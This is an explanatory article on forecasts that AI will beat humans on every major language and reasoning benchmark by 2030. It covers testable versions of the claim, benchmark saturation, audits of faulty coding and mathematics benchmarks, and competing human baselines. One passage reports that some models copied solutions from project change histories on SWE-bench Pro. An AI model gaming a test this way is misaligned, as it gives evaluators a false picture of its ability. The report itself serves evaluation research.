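# Forecasts that AI will surpass human performance on all major language and reasoning benchmarks by around 2030

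## What the forecast says and how to make it testable

Some forecasters predict that by around 2030 artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do better than people on every major test of language and reasoning. They take published scores for each test and extend the trend in the best AI results until it reaches a human score. Some also treat this projected crossing as a sign that AI with general, human-level ability is near.

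A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with people. A very simple benchmark might include this question: if a cup stands on a table and someone pushes the table a metre to the left, where is the cup now? *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, recounts that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used a version of this question in 2022. He argued that a machine trained on text would never learn such things, because no text explains them. Within a few months, OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency, and its successor GPT-4 answered it easily.

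Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions like this one, each with four possible answers and one point for a correct choice. Random guessing earns about 25%. If 50 adults take the test and average 94%, that average is the human baseline, the score from a stated group of people that AI has to pass. The relevant AI systems are frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date. The crossing date is the day the best of them reaches 94%. If six of the 200 answer keys are wrong, someone who solves every question scores only 97%, which is the benchmark's ceiling. Once several frontier models score 96% or 97%, their scores no longer show which is better, and researchers call the benchmark saturated.

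A model can pass the human baseline on a benchmark well before it saturates the benchmark. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly cannot, even with half an hour of web searching. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4 did little better than guessing on it in 2023, and in 2024 OpenAI's o1 reached 70%, which was about level with the PhDs but still 30 points below a perfect score.

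### Four versions of the claim

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a blunt version of the forecast at Stanford University in March 2024. SIEPR's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024), an account from the Stanford institute that hosted the talk, reports his prediction that AI will be able to pass every test a human takes, including specialised medical licensing exams, "in as little as five years". PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO*, a news report, quotes him on "every single test that you can possibly imagine". He guessed that in five years "we'll do well on every single one".

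These two wordings make different forecasts. Passing a licensing exam means reaching a pass mark, which may be well below the average candidate's score. To "do well" is vaguer, and neither phrase means outperforming people. "As little as five years" is also the early end of a range, while the quotation gives a best guess. Huang raised a similar problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a person, when he said that "you need to know what the definition of success is".

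Definitions can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires that businesses put the machines to work, the median in the same survey was 2116. (They add that plenty of disagreement survives even when people share a definition and look at the same data.)

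For the benchmark forecast, most of the confusion comes from four claims that sound alike.

| Version | It succeeds if, by the deadline | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Most-tests | the best AI score beats the human baseline on more than a stated share of current benchmarks, say half | the share falls short |
| Fixed-list | the best AI score beats the human baseline on every benchmark that exists today | a single benchmark on the list still stands |
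| Open-list | the same holds for every benchmark published before 2030, including those nobody has written yet | a single benchmark, old or new, still stands |
| Single-model | one model beats the human baseline on every benchmark that exists today | no model does so alone, even if several cover the list between them |

By late 2026, AI had already passed the human baseline on many well-known benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Whether these count as "most" major benchmarks depends on the list, but a forecast about most benchmarks would now largely describe the past. The main open question is when AI will surpass humans on all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI makes a similar distinction in *AI in 2030*, which treats it as fairly certain that AI will solve many challenging benchmarks by 2030, but uncertain when it will solve all of them, since some showed no progress yet.

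A forecaster can be confident about each benchmark and still have good reason to doubt that AI will surpass human performance on all of them. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks, and AI has a 95% chance of surpassing human performance on each by the deadline. The most-tests version of the forecast is then almost certain to come true. If the 20 outcomes are independent, the fixed-list version has a chance of 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With 50 benchmarks, it drops to about 8%. Real outcomes aren't independent, because a better model tends to gain on many tests at once. This pushes the chance for 20 benchmarks above 36%, though it can't exceed 95%.

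The open-list version could fail even if AI progress doesn't slow, because researchers write new benchmarks to replace saturated ones and pick tasks that current models fail. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. At that pace, a hard benchmark published in December 2029 could easily remain unsaturated until late 2031, after the forecast's deadline. A forecaster can fix this by counting only benchmarks that are at least two years old at the deadline, but this makes the claim weaker.

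The single-model version is stricter than the fixed-list version in another way. If one model beats people on 19 of 20 benchmarks and a second model, weaker overall, beats them on the twentieth, the fixed-list version is satisfied even though no single model beats people on all 20. Any model that satisfied the single-model version would also satisfy the fixed-list version, so a forecaster who gives the single-model version the higher probability has made a mistake.

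### Five things to fix in advance

A forecast is testable if two people who disagree about it today would have to agree, once its date arrives, on whether it came true. This requires the forecaster to specify five things.

A testable forecast must first list its tests, down to the edition and difficulty level. The 80,000 Hours article restates its author's August 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4, an even harder set than the original. The forecast was plainly too slow, but the article's version names no tier, so it is hard to say by exactly how much.

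The result also depends on which humans AI is compared with. A GPQA Diamond score that beats educated non-experts may still fall short of PhDs in the field. The comparison stops being useful when the human score is zero, as it is for Epoch AI's newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which holds 50 research problems that no person had solved. 80,000 Hours reports that Epoch AI listed six as solved by AI in September 2026. That is a score of only 12%, but it passes the benchmark if the rule is to beat the human score.

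The forecaster also has to state the rules for tools and attempts. The software around a model during a test, which researchers call the harness, determines what tools and memory the model has and how many tries it gets. One common technique is to have a model solve the same problem 100 or 1,000 times and submit the most frequent answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as the model thought for longer, up to 100 times the normal time. If a forecast doesn't limit attempts and thinking time, its author can claim success later by allowing more of either. People need rules as well, such as how long they have and whether they can use a search engine.

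The forecaster should give a specific day as the deadline, because "by around 2030" could mean 1 January 2030 or 31 December 2030, and a year is half the time that benchmarks often last. The forecaster should also specify whether the model must be released or its score published by that day, and whether one model has to pass every test or the best model on each test counts. Huang's "we'll do well" refers to the computer science industry as a whole, which suggests that the best model on each test counts.

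A version of the forecast that anyone could check might read: "By 31 December 2030, for each of 20 named benchmarks in their 31 December 2026 editions, at least one AI model will have a published score above the average of the human group named for that benchmark. Both the models and the humans must have had one attempt per question and no internet access. Different models may count for different benchmarks."

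### Who makes the forecast, and on what grounds

Heads of AI companies tend to state the conclusion without the list. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if the exponential trend continues. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2026 that AGI was only a few years out. Both, like Huang, stand to gain when investors believe this, so the trend deserves more attention than their authority. The 80,000 Hours article that quotes Amodei and Hassabis says that they are too optimistic but that the underlying case is serious.

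His own argument uses benchmark trends to support a larger conclusion about AGI, which he defines as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Models have repeatedly gone from near-total failure to above-human scores within a couple of years. He attributes the gains to larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct answers), longer thinking time per question, and software that lets models carry out tasks of many steps. He expects developers to be able to sustain all four until at least 2028, and shortages of chips, electricity and researchers to begin limiting them around 2030. He argues that either AI will be good enough by then to speed up its own development, or progress will slow.

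The article relies most on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR sorts tasks in coding, cybersecurity and AI research by how long they take human experts, and measures how long a task can be before models fail too often. According to the article, frontier models in September 2026 managed tasks of about three hours at 80% reliability, and that length had been doubling every four months since 2024. At that rate, models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, after 5.8 doublings, or 23 months. That would be August 2028, which agrees with the article's projection of month-long tasks in 2028. However, the measure tracks task length and has no human score for AI to surpass, so the trend can support a belief in AGI but doesn't settle any of the four benchmark claims.

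The author gives very rough odds of 40% that AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% that it gets there more slowly but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. He says these odds can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

He thinks the strongest case against him is that AI will probably become superhuman at clearly defined, discrete tasks, including much of mathematics and coding, but may stay poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context. Answers in such work can't be checked quickly, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. He replies that AI is also improving quickly on messier tasks, though from a lower base. For the benchmark forecast, the concession about clearly defined tasks matters more than his reply, because benchmarks have to be scored and so consist mostly of such tasks. A sceptic can therefore fully accept the fixed-list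 version of the forecast and still reject AGI by 2030, on the ground that work differs from tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, makes a much weaker claim. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find little expert consensus on the path to 2030 and describe four scenarios, developed with the OECD, that they consider plausible. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of human help. If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI resembles an expert collaborator that can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks.

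The most-tests version would hold even if progress stalled, since models would keep the scores they had already achieved. The fixed-list version would probably fail in a stall, because models would not yet have surpassed people on every listed benchmark. Only the accelerating scenario describes AI that equals people across cognitive tasks in general, and even then the open-list version could fail because of a benchmark published a month before the deadline.

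Progress since the report came out in February 2026 counts against its slowest scenario, in which gains level off soon after 2025. The longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time were about 2.5 hours long in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and more than 16 hours long by September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. The report's projection that AI will handle tasks of several days by 2030 also assumes that task length doubles every seven months, which is slower than the recent pace. A stall could still begin in 2027, and neither figure is evidence about benchmarks on which AI has yet to make progress.

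To turn the claim into a date, a forecaster has to choose the benchmarks, check that a correct solver could pass them, measure the human group's performance, rescale the scores so that different tests are comparable, fit a curve to each test's scores, and pool them on one scale. The forecaster can then use results up to December 2026 to check how well such forecasts have done. The remaining, harder questions are whether a high score reflects the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, and what surpassing humans on every benchmark would show about general ability.

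## Choosing the benchmarks and checking that they can be passed

The date on which AI passes "every major benchmark" depends on which benchmarks count as major. Suppose AI surpasses human performance on six tests, one each in 2023, 2024, 2025, 2027, 2028 and 2033. If only the first four count, the date is 2027. Adding the fifth moves it to 2028, and adding the sixth moves it to 2033, though AI is equally capable in every case. A forecaster who picks tests by hand can get almost any date, so the choice needs a rule that someone else could apply.

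### Three rules for drawing up the list

One way to choose benchmarks is to take those that AI developers cite most often when they release a model. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) started this way in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, left out any with images, unclear scoring or out-of-date results, and added some to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages, for a final list of 60.

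Anyone can check a list made this way, but the threshold matters a lot because a claim about all 190 tests is far harder to satisfy than a claim about 60. Counting mentions over several years also favours old tests, many of which AI passed long ago. Developers choose which tests to report, and they have an obvious reason to prefer those that make a new model look good.

A forecaster could instead adopt a published index, in which an outside organisation scores many models on a set of tests and updates the set over time. These updates can change what the forecast covers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a dashboard of this kind. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that CAIS adopted SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, because models were nearing the ceiling of an older set, SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has since dropped SWE-bench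 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company had caught some models copying solutions from the projects' change histories. A forecast about "every test in the index on 31 December 2030" has the same weakness as the open-list version, because harder tests may have been added by then. The forecaster can avoid this by naming today's edition of the index.

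The remaining rule is to have a panel fix the list in advance. The panel can include skills that developers rarely report, and nobody can change the target later. But benchmarks become outdated, and Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the slides for a conference talk on the study, that regulators with fixed lists often can't update them fast enough. A fixed list can also lock in a bad test. A panel that met in March 2026 and followed OpenAI's advice would have chosen SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI stopped recommending four months later.

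For a forecast that must be judged true or false in 2030, the panel's list still seems the best choice, provided the panel says beforehand how it will handle faulty tests. It could accept corrected editions and drop tests that nobody corrects, but never add or remove a test because of how well AI does on it.

### How authors select for difficulty

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) recounts that researchers introduced GPQA, SWE-bench and MMMU (university-level questions with images) in 2023 to test the limits of increasingly capable systems. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that it used to be almost too easy to write a benchmark on which models started at zero. Benchmark writers now have to look harder for such tasks, and they sometimes misjudge how difficult a task will be for models. While Burnham's colleague Tom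 Adamczewski was still developing MirrorCode, in which AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, models became able to do many of his early tasks. GPQA lasted about two years, which Burnham considers impressive.

A new benchmark starts with a low AI score partly because its authors looked for tasks that models fail, so the score isn't a fair sample of what AI can do in that subject. The benchmarks that AI went on to pass quickly were also mostly ones that authors could score cheaply and that were slightly too hard for the models of the time, so the record that forecasters work from may be a poor guide to other kinds of tasks.

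Some benchmark developers try every candidate question on current models and keep only the ones the models get wrong. Akhtar and colleagues mention Dynabench, which keeps collecting adversarial questions so that the test stays hard as models improve. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly and the developers keep the other 300, that model scores 0% on the finished benchmark. A second model that is no better overall but makes unrelated mistakes would get about 70% of the 300 right. Real models share many mistakes, so the second score would be lower than 70%, but on a chart it would still look like rapid progress. Human scores aren't lowered in this way, because nobody removed the questions that people answered correctly.

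### Easy for people, or hard for everyone

Some tests are easy for most people and hard for AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes an informal one. Staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI had no proper human baseline, but a few trials suggested that people could finish in well under half an hour. AI does better on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, where models have come close to the average human score in a year and a half.

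Other tests are hard for nearly everyone. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Most adults would score zero, so a model could beat the average adult by solving a handful of problems. On the furniture test, it would probably need a nearly perfect score to do so. A few everyday tests can therefore keep a forecast from coming true even after AI has surpassed the average adult in advanced mathematics.

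The forecast also depends on what "language and reasoning" covers. A forecaster who counts only text-based tests excludes the furniture test, which requires vision, and with it an area where Epoch AI judges that AI lags. Epoch AI calls the usual recipe for a reasoning test (text only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts within hours) obsolete, and advises test designers to give up at least one of these features. A forecast limited to tests that follow the old recipe is much more likely to come true than one that includes tests that depart from it.

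### What "all" demands

AI will have passed every test only when it passes the one that takes it longest, so it can be likely to pass each test by a given date but unlikely to pass them all, as with the 20 benchmarks earlier. If AI has a 90% chance of passing each of ten tests by the end of 2030, its chance of passing all ten is about 35% if the outcomes are independent, and 90% if it passes either all ten or none. To have a 90% chance of passing ten independent tests, AI would need about a 99% chance on each.

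The true figure is probably somewhere in between. For example, there might be an 80% chance that progress stays fast, which would give AI a 97% chance of passing each test, and a 20% chance that progress slows, which would give it a 62% chance. The overall chance for each test is still 90%, but the chance of passing all ten is about 59%.

A single hard test can determine the odds for the whole list. If AI is certain to pass nine tests and has a 30% chance of passing the tenth, it has a 30% chance of passing all ten. Median dates for individual tests can mislead for a similar reason. A forecaster who gives 2028 as the median crossing date for each of ten independent tests implies about a one in a thousand chance that AI will have passed them all by then. The median date for the whole list comes when the chance of having passed each test reaches about 93%, which may be years later.

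### Audits of faulty tests

These chances rest on the assumption that a capable enough model could pass every test. Faulty items can make a test impossible to pass, and three audits in 2026 found far more of them than the benchmarks' developers had expected.

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source Python project and a developer fixed. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, and writes its own fix. It passes only if its fix satisfies automated tests that it isn't shown. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks, after three engineers had independently reviewed each one.

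The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details that the task description didn't specify. For example, one task's tests rejected any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for, such as fixing two other bugs that the original developer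 had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI looked at, all of which had given a model trouble. The 82 tasks behind it are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. A curve that assumes a maximum of 100% would then give the wrong crossing date.

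In practice, the limit on scores was less strict than this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had been trained on the benchmark's material. The human baseline is also a problem, because the checks come from the original developer's own fix, so that developer passes every task automatically. A forecaster who therefore sets the baseline at 100% is requiring AI to match whatever the developer happened to do.

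OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited it too. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and the group judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

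The ceiling was higher than 70%, since the best model had already scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers found faults in all but 482 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Some of these had checks that accepted incomplete fixes, which can raise a score, but the engineers named this as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks whose main problem was something else, perhaps through good guesses or prior knowledge of the project.

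Epoch AI audited all of FrontierMath, its own benchmark. When it first released the problems, it estimated that 7% contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. It released the corrected edition on 12 June, having fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

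Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected edition of FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On the old edition, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported records of 50% and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Fable 5 is a newer model, so these figures can't show how much of the difference comes from better AI and how much from a better answer key. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, 19 needed correction or removal. If correct answers to those 19 would have earned nothing, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and a forecast that AI would saturate Tier 4 would have failed because of the answer key.

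None of these audits was independent. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and sells models that all three benchmarks rank, and Epoch AI was checking its own work. But each audit embarrassed the organisation that ran it, which makes the findings easier to believe.

### Saturation and stagnation across 60 benchmarks

When the top models' scores cluster below 100%, the models may have reached the benchmark's ceiling or may only be stuck for now. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but still some way below it. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, and Akhtar and Reuel give the first edition of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example.

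To measure this, they take the scores of a benchmark's top five models, written as fractions, and ask whether the gap between the first (s₁) and the fifth (s₅) is large compared with the noise. With n questions, they estimate the noise as

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, instead of by n as in the textbook formula, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. They then calculate R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and the saturation index is e to the power of −R². The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. An index of 0.7 or more, which requires a gap smaller than about 0.6 SE, counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

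On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. With 500 questions, SE is 0.034, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | mixed tasks, regularly renewed | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 |
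| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level academic questions | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had very high saturation. However, the index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500 although the top models score only about 79% on it, and Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated. The index also doesn't use human scores, so the result doesn't mean that AI has beaten people on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

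The count of 29 also depends on the square root. With the textbook formula, the index for MATH-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated is much more reliable than the count. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the textbook formula on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation level on a five-level scale.

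They also looked for features that predict saturation. When they put all the features into a single statistical model, the two most consistent predictors were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. Age alone had a modest effect that was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller SE, which lowers the index for the same scores. With 50,000 questions instead of 500, MATH-500 would have an index of 0.42.

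Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Open-ended benchmarks showed no clear difference from multiple-choice ones, and tests in several languages looked more durable mainly because they were newer. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had known faults, ranging from wrong answers to contamination. The faulty benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the faults may not be the reason.

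Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and those with private test sets, and they advise benchmark authors not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from secrecy.

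## Setting the human baseline

GPQA Diamond has at least three human baselines. Skilled people from other fields scored about 22%, one group of PhD-level experts scored about 70%, and another scored about 81%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, which is higher than the skilled non-experts scored. A model that scores 75% outperforms only one of the two expert groups. When AI surpassed humans on this test therefore depends on which humans the forecaster means, and many other benchmarks have the same problem.

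### Who takes the test

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gathers human scores from the research literature and sorts the people tested into four groups. Average humans are non-specialists, often crowd workers paid to do small online tasks. Skilled generalists have an advanced education in a field other than the test's. Domain experts have a PhD in the test's field, are working towards one, or practise the profession. Top performers include olympiad medallists and the best player of a game. The Lab lists scores from pooled answers separately, as committee scores.

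| Benchmark | Who took it | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | people with or working towards a PhD in another field | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited | 69.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | people with or working towards a PhD in the field | 81.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | crowd workers | 34.5% |
| MMLU | experts, as the test's developers estimated | 89.8% |
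| MATH (competition mathematics) | one doctoral student in computer science | 40% |
| MATH | one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| SimpleBench (trick questions) | nine non-specialists | 83.7% |
| VPCT (simple physics in pictures) | three volunteers | 100% |
| OSWorld (tasks on a computer) | computer science students new to the software | 72.4% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 strong undergraduates and experts, in teams, all counted together | 35% |

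MMLU's developers estimated its human baseline of 89.8% from the marks of students at the 95th percentile, and nobody actually sat the test and got that score. The figure describes someone who would come near the top in every subject on the test, including law, medicine and physics, and such a person probably doesn't exist.

Expert scores on GPQA depend on which questions are counted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored 65% on the full set, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised as their own. GPQA's developers chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had got them right and most non-experts had got them wrong. That choice raises the experts' score and lowers everyone else's, which helps explain how skilled non-experts could do worse than chance. OpenAI later recruited its own experts and tested them on questions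 that others had already selected, so their score of 70% is probably the fairer figure.

A forecast about all benchmarks also lacks a single human baseline, because researchers tend to give hard tests to experts and easy ones to crowd workers. The Lab found only two to four scores for most of its groups. Taking the best-known baseline for each test may mean comparing AI with a crowd worker on one and an olympiad medallist on the next. A more consistent rule would be to use ordinary adults for tests that need no special training and experts in the field for tests that do, though no single person could match all of those scores.

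### Individuals, teams and the best of many

Pooling can greatly raise a human score. If ten people each solve 20% of a test's problems, their pooled score is 20% when they all solve the same ones, but about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) when their successes are independent. The 35% on FrontierMath is a pooled score, because it counts every problem that at least one team solved. Any single team would have scored lower, unless it solved everything the others did.

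AI can also pool answers, by taking a vote among many attempts. Pooling only one side's answers favours that side, as when one volunteer is compared with the consensus of 1,000 AI attempts. The forecaster should allow both sides the same kind of pooling, or none.

The baseline can also be set by typical people or by the best ones. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, scores a player partly on how few actions each level takes compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first used the second-best human player as this baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announces a change to the median player on each level, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the lowest number of actions, however well someone played afterwards. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score per level from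 100% to 115%. The two changes added only about half a point to scores, but a forecast that refers to "the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3" without a date now has two possible meanings.

The same study shows how large the gap may be between what people can do as a group and what one person can do. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public and states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. In its figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

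### Time and tools

The FrontierMath teams could use the internet but had only four and a half hours, about as long as an expert may need for one problem, so the 35% figure partly reflects the time limit. It is also not directly comparable with AI scores on the new edition, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in 2026, after the competition.

Denying people their usual tools can lower a score much further. Margondai and colleagues describe an evaluation in which 21 physicians diagnosed cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and averaged 20%, while an AI system scored 80% to 85.5%. The physicians were generalists, the cases were unusually difficult, and the researchers barred the physicians from using search engines or asking colleagues. The result is a fair measure of what a generalist can diagnose from memory, but it is much weaker evidence of whether AI would beat a hospital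 doctor who can look things up and call a specialist.

If the claim is that AI beats people at a job, people should be tested with the tools they normally use in that job, even if the model is tested without them. A model can recall far more than a person, and a search engine narrows that gap.

### ARC-AGI-2: one test, several human scores

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two tries to get every cell right.

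*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. For the evaluation sets, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved in two tries or fewer. At the launch in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed two human scores for the benchmark, 100% for a panel of "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average.

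The human baseline is 100% because ARC Prize removed every puzzle that would have lowered it. Individual testers could still have performed fairly modestly. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 99.6% of the time. Some very hard puzzles also get through. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

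There is less agreement about the average than the launch table suggests.

| What the figure counts | Human score | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside estimate of the average on the semi-private puzzles | 53% or lower | by December 2025 |
| The average in the launch table | 60% | by December 2025 |
| All attempts, including those on puzzles later dropped | 62% | by December 2025 |
| The average on the 120 public evaluation puzzles | 66% | by December 2025 |
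| The average by puzzle, after selection | 75% | December 2025 |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | not by July 2026 |

The lowest figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that reworks ARC Prize's own data. On average, about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet and uses to score commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says that about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, so about 48% to 53% of those who attempted a puzzle solved it.

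This estimate may be too low. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the page from which researchers download the puzzles, gives 66% for the public evaluation set, and ARC Prize matched the semi-private set to it in difficulty. If 4.8 solvers were 66% of those who attempted each puzzle, only about seven people attempted it, which is possible because Chollet and colleagues put the number between two and ten. The 75% may be too high if, as argued in the forum post, it includes the easier training puzzles.

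These averages all probably understate what people could do if they tried hard on every puzzle. Chollet and colleagues counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked at a difficult puzzle for ten seconds and moved on counted as failing it. Participants earned $5 for each solution and had 90 minutes, so moving on was often the sensible choice, as the forum post points out.

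The best model that Chollet and colleagues listed in May 2025 scored 3%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by 25 December the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles, using GPT-5.2 with its own harness. The two scores come from different sets, but they suggest a gain of about ten points a month. At that pace, using a human baseline of 66% instead of 53% delays the date when AI passes it by five or six weeks, so the dispute about the average matters little to a forecast for 2030.

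Choosing 100% matters much more. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, which matched the previous best. The crossing date on this definition is at least seven months later than on the others, and it may never come if a few puzzles have faulty or ambiguous solutions. (The forum post predicts that no score will ever exceed 95%, though its author had not expected one of 85% either.)

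Writers using different definitions of the human baseline have already contradicted each other about the same month. The Decoder described Poetiq's result as well beyond human level, while Margondai and colleagues wrote that the best verified commercial systems were still far below the human baseline at the end of 2025. They were referring to partly different systems, but most of the disagreement comes from the different human scores they used.

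A baseline of 60% to 66% seems the most reasonable for the claim that AI does better than a typical person. The 100% baseline suits the stricter claim that AI can solve every puzzle that at least some ordinary people can solve. Both claims are worth forecasting, as long as the forecaster doesn't present the weaker one as the stricter one.

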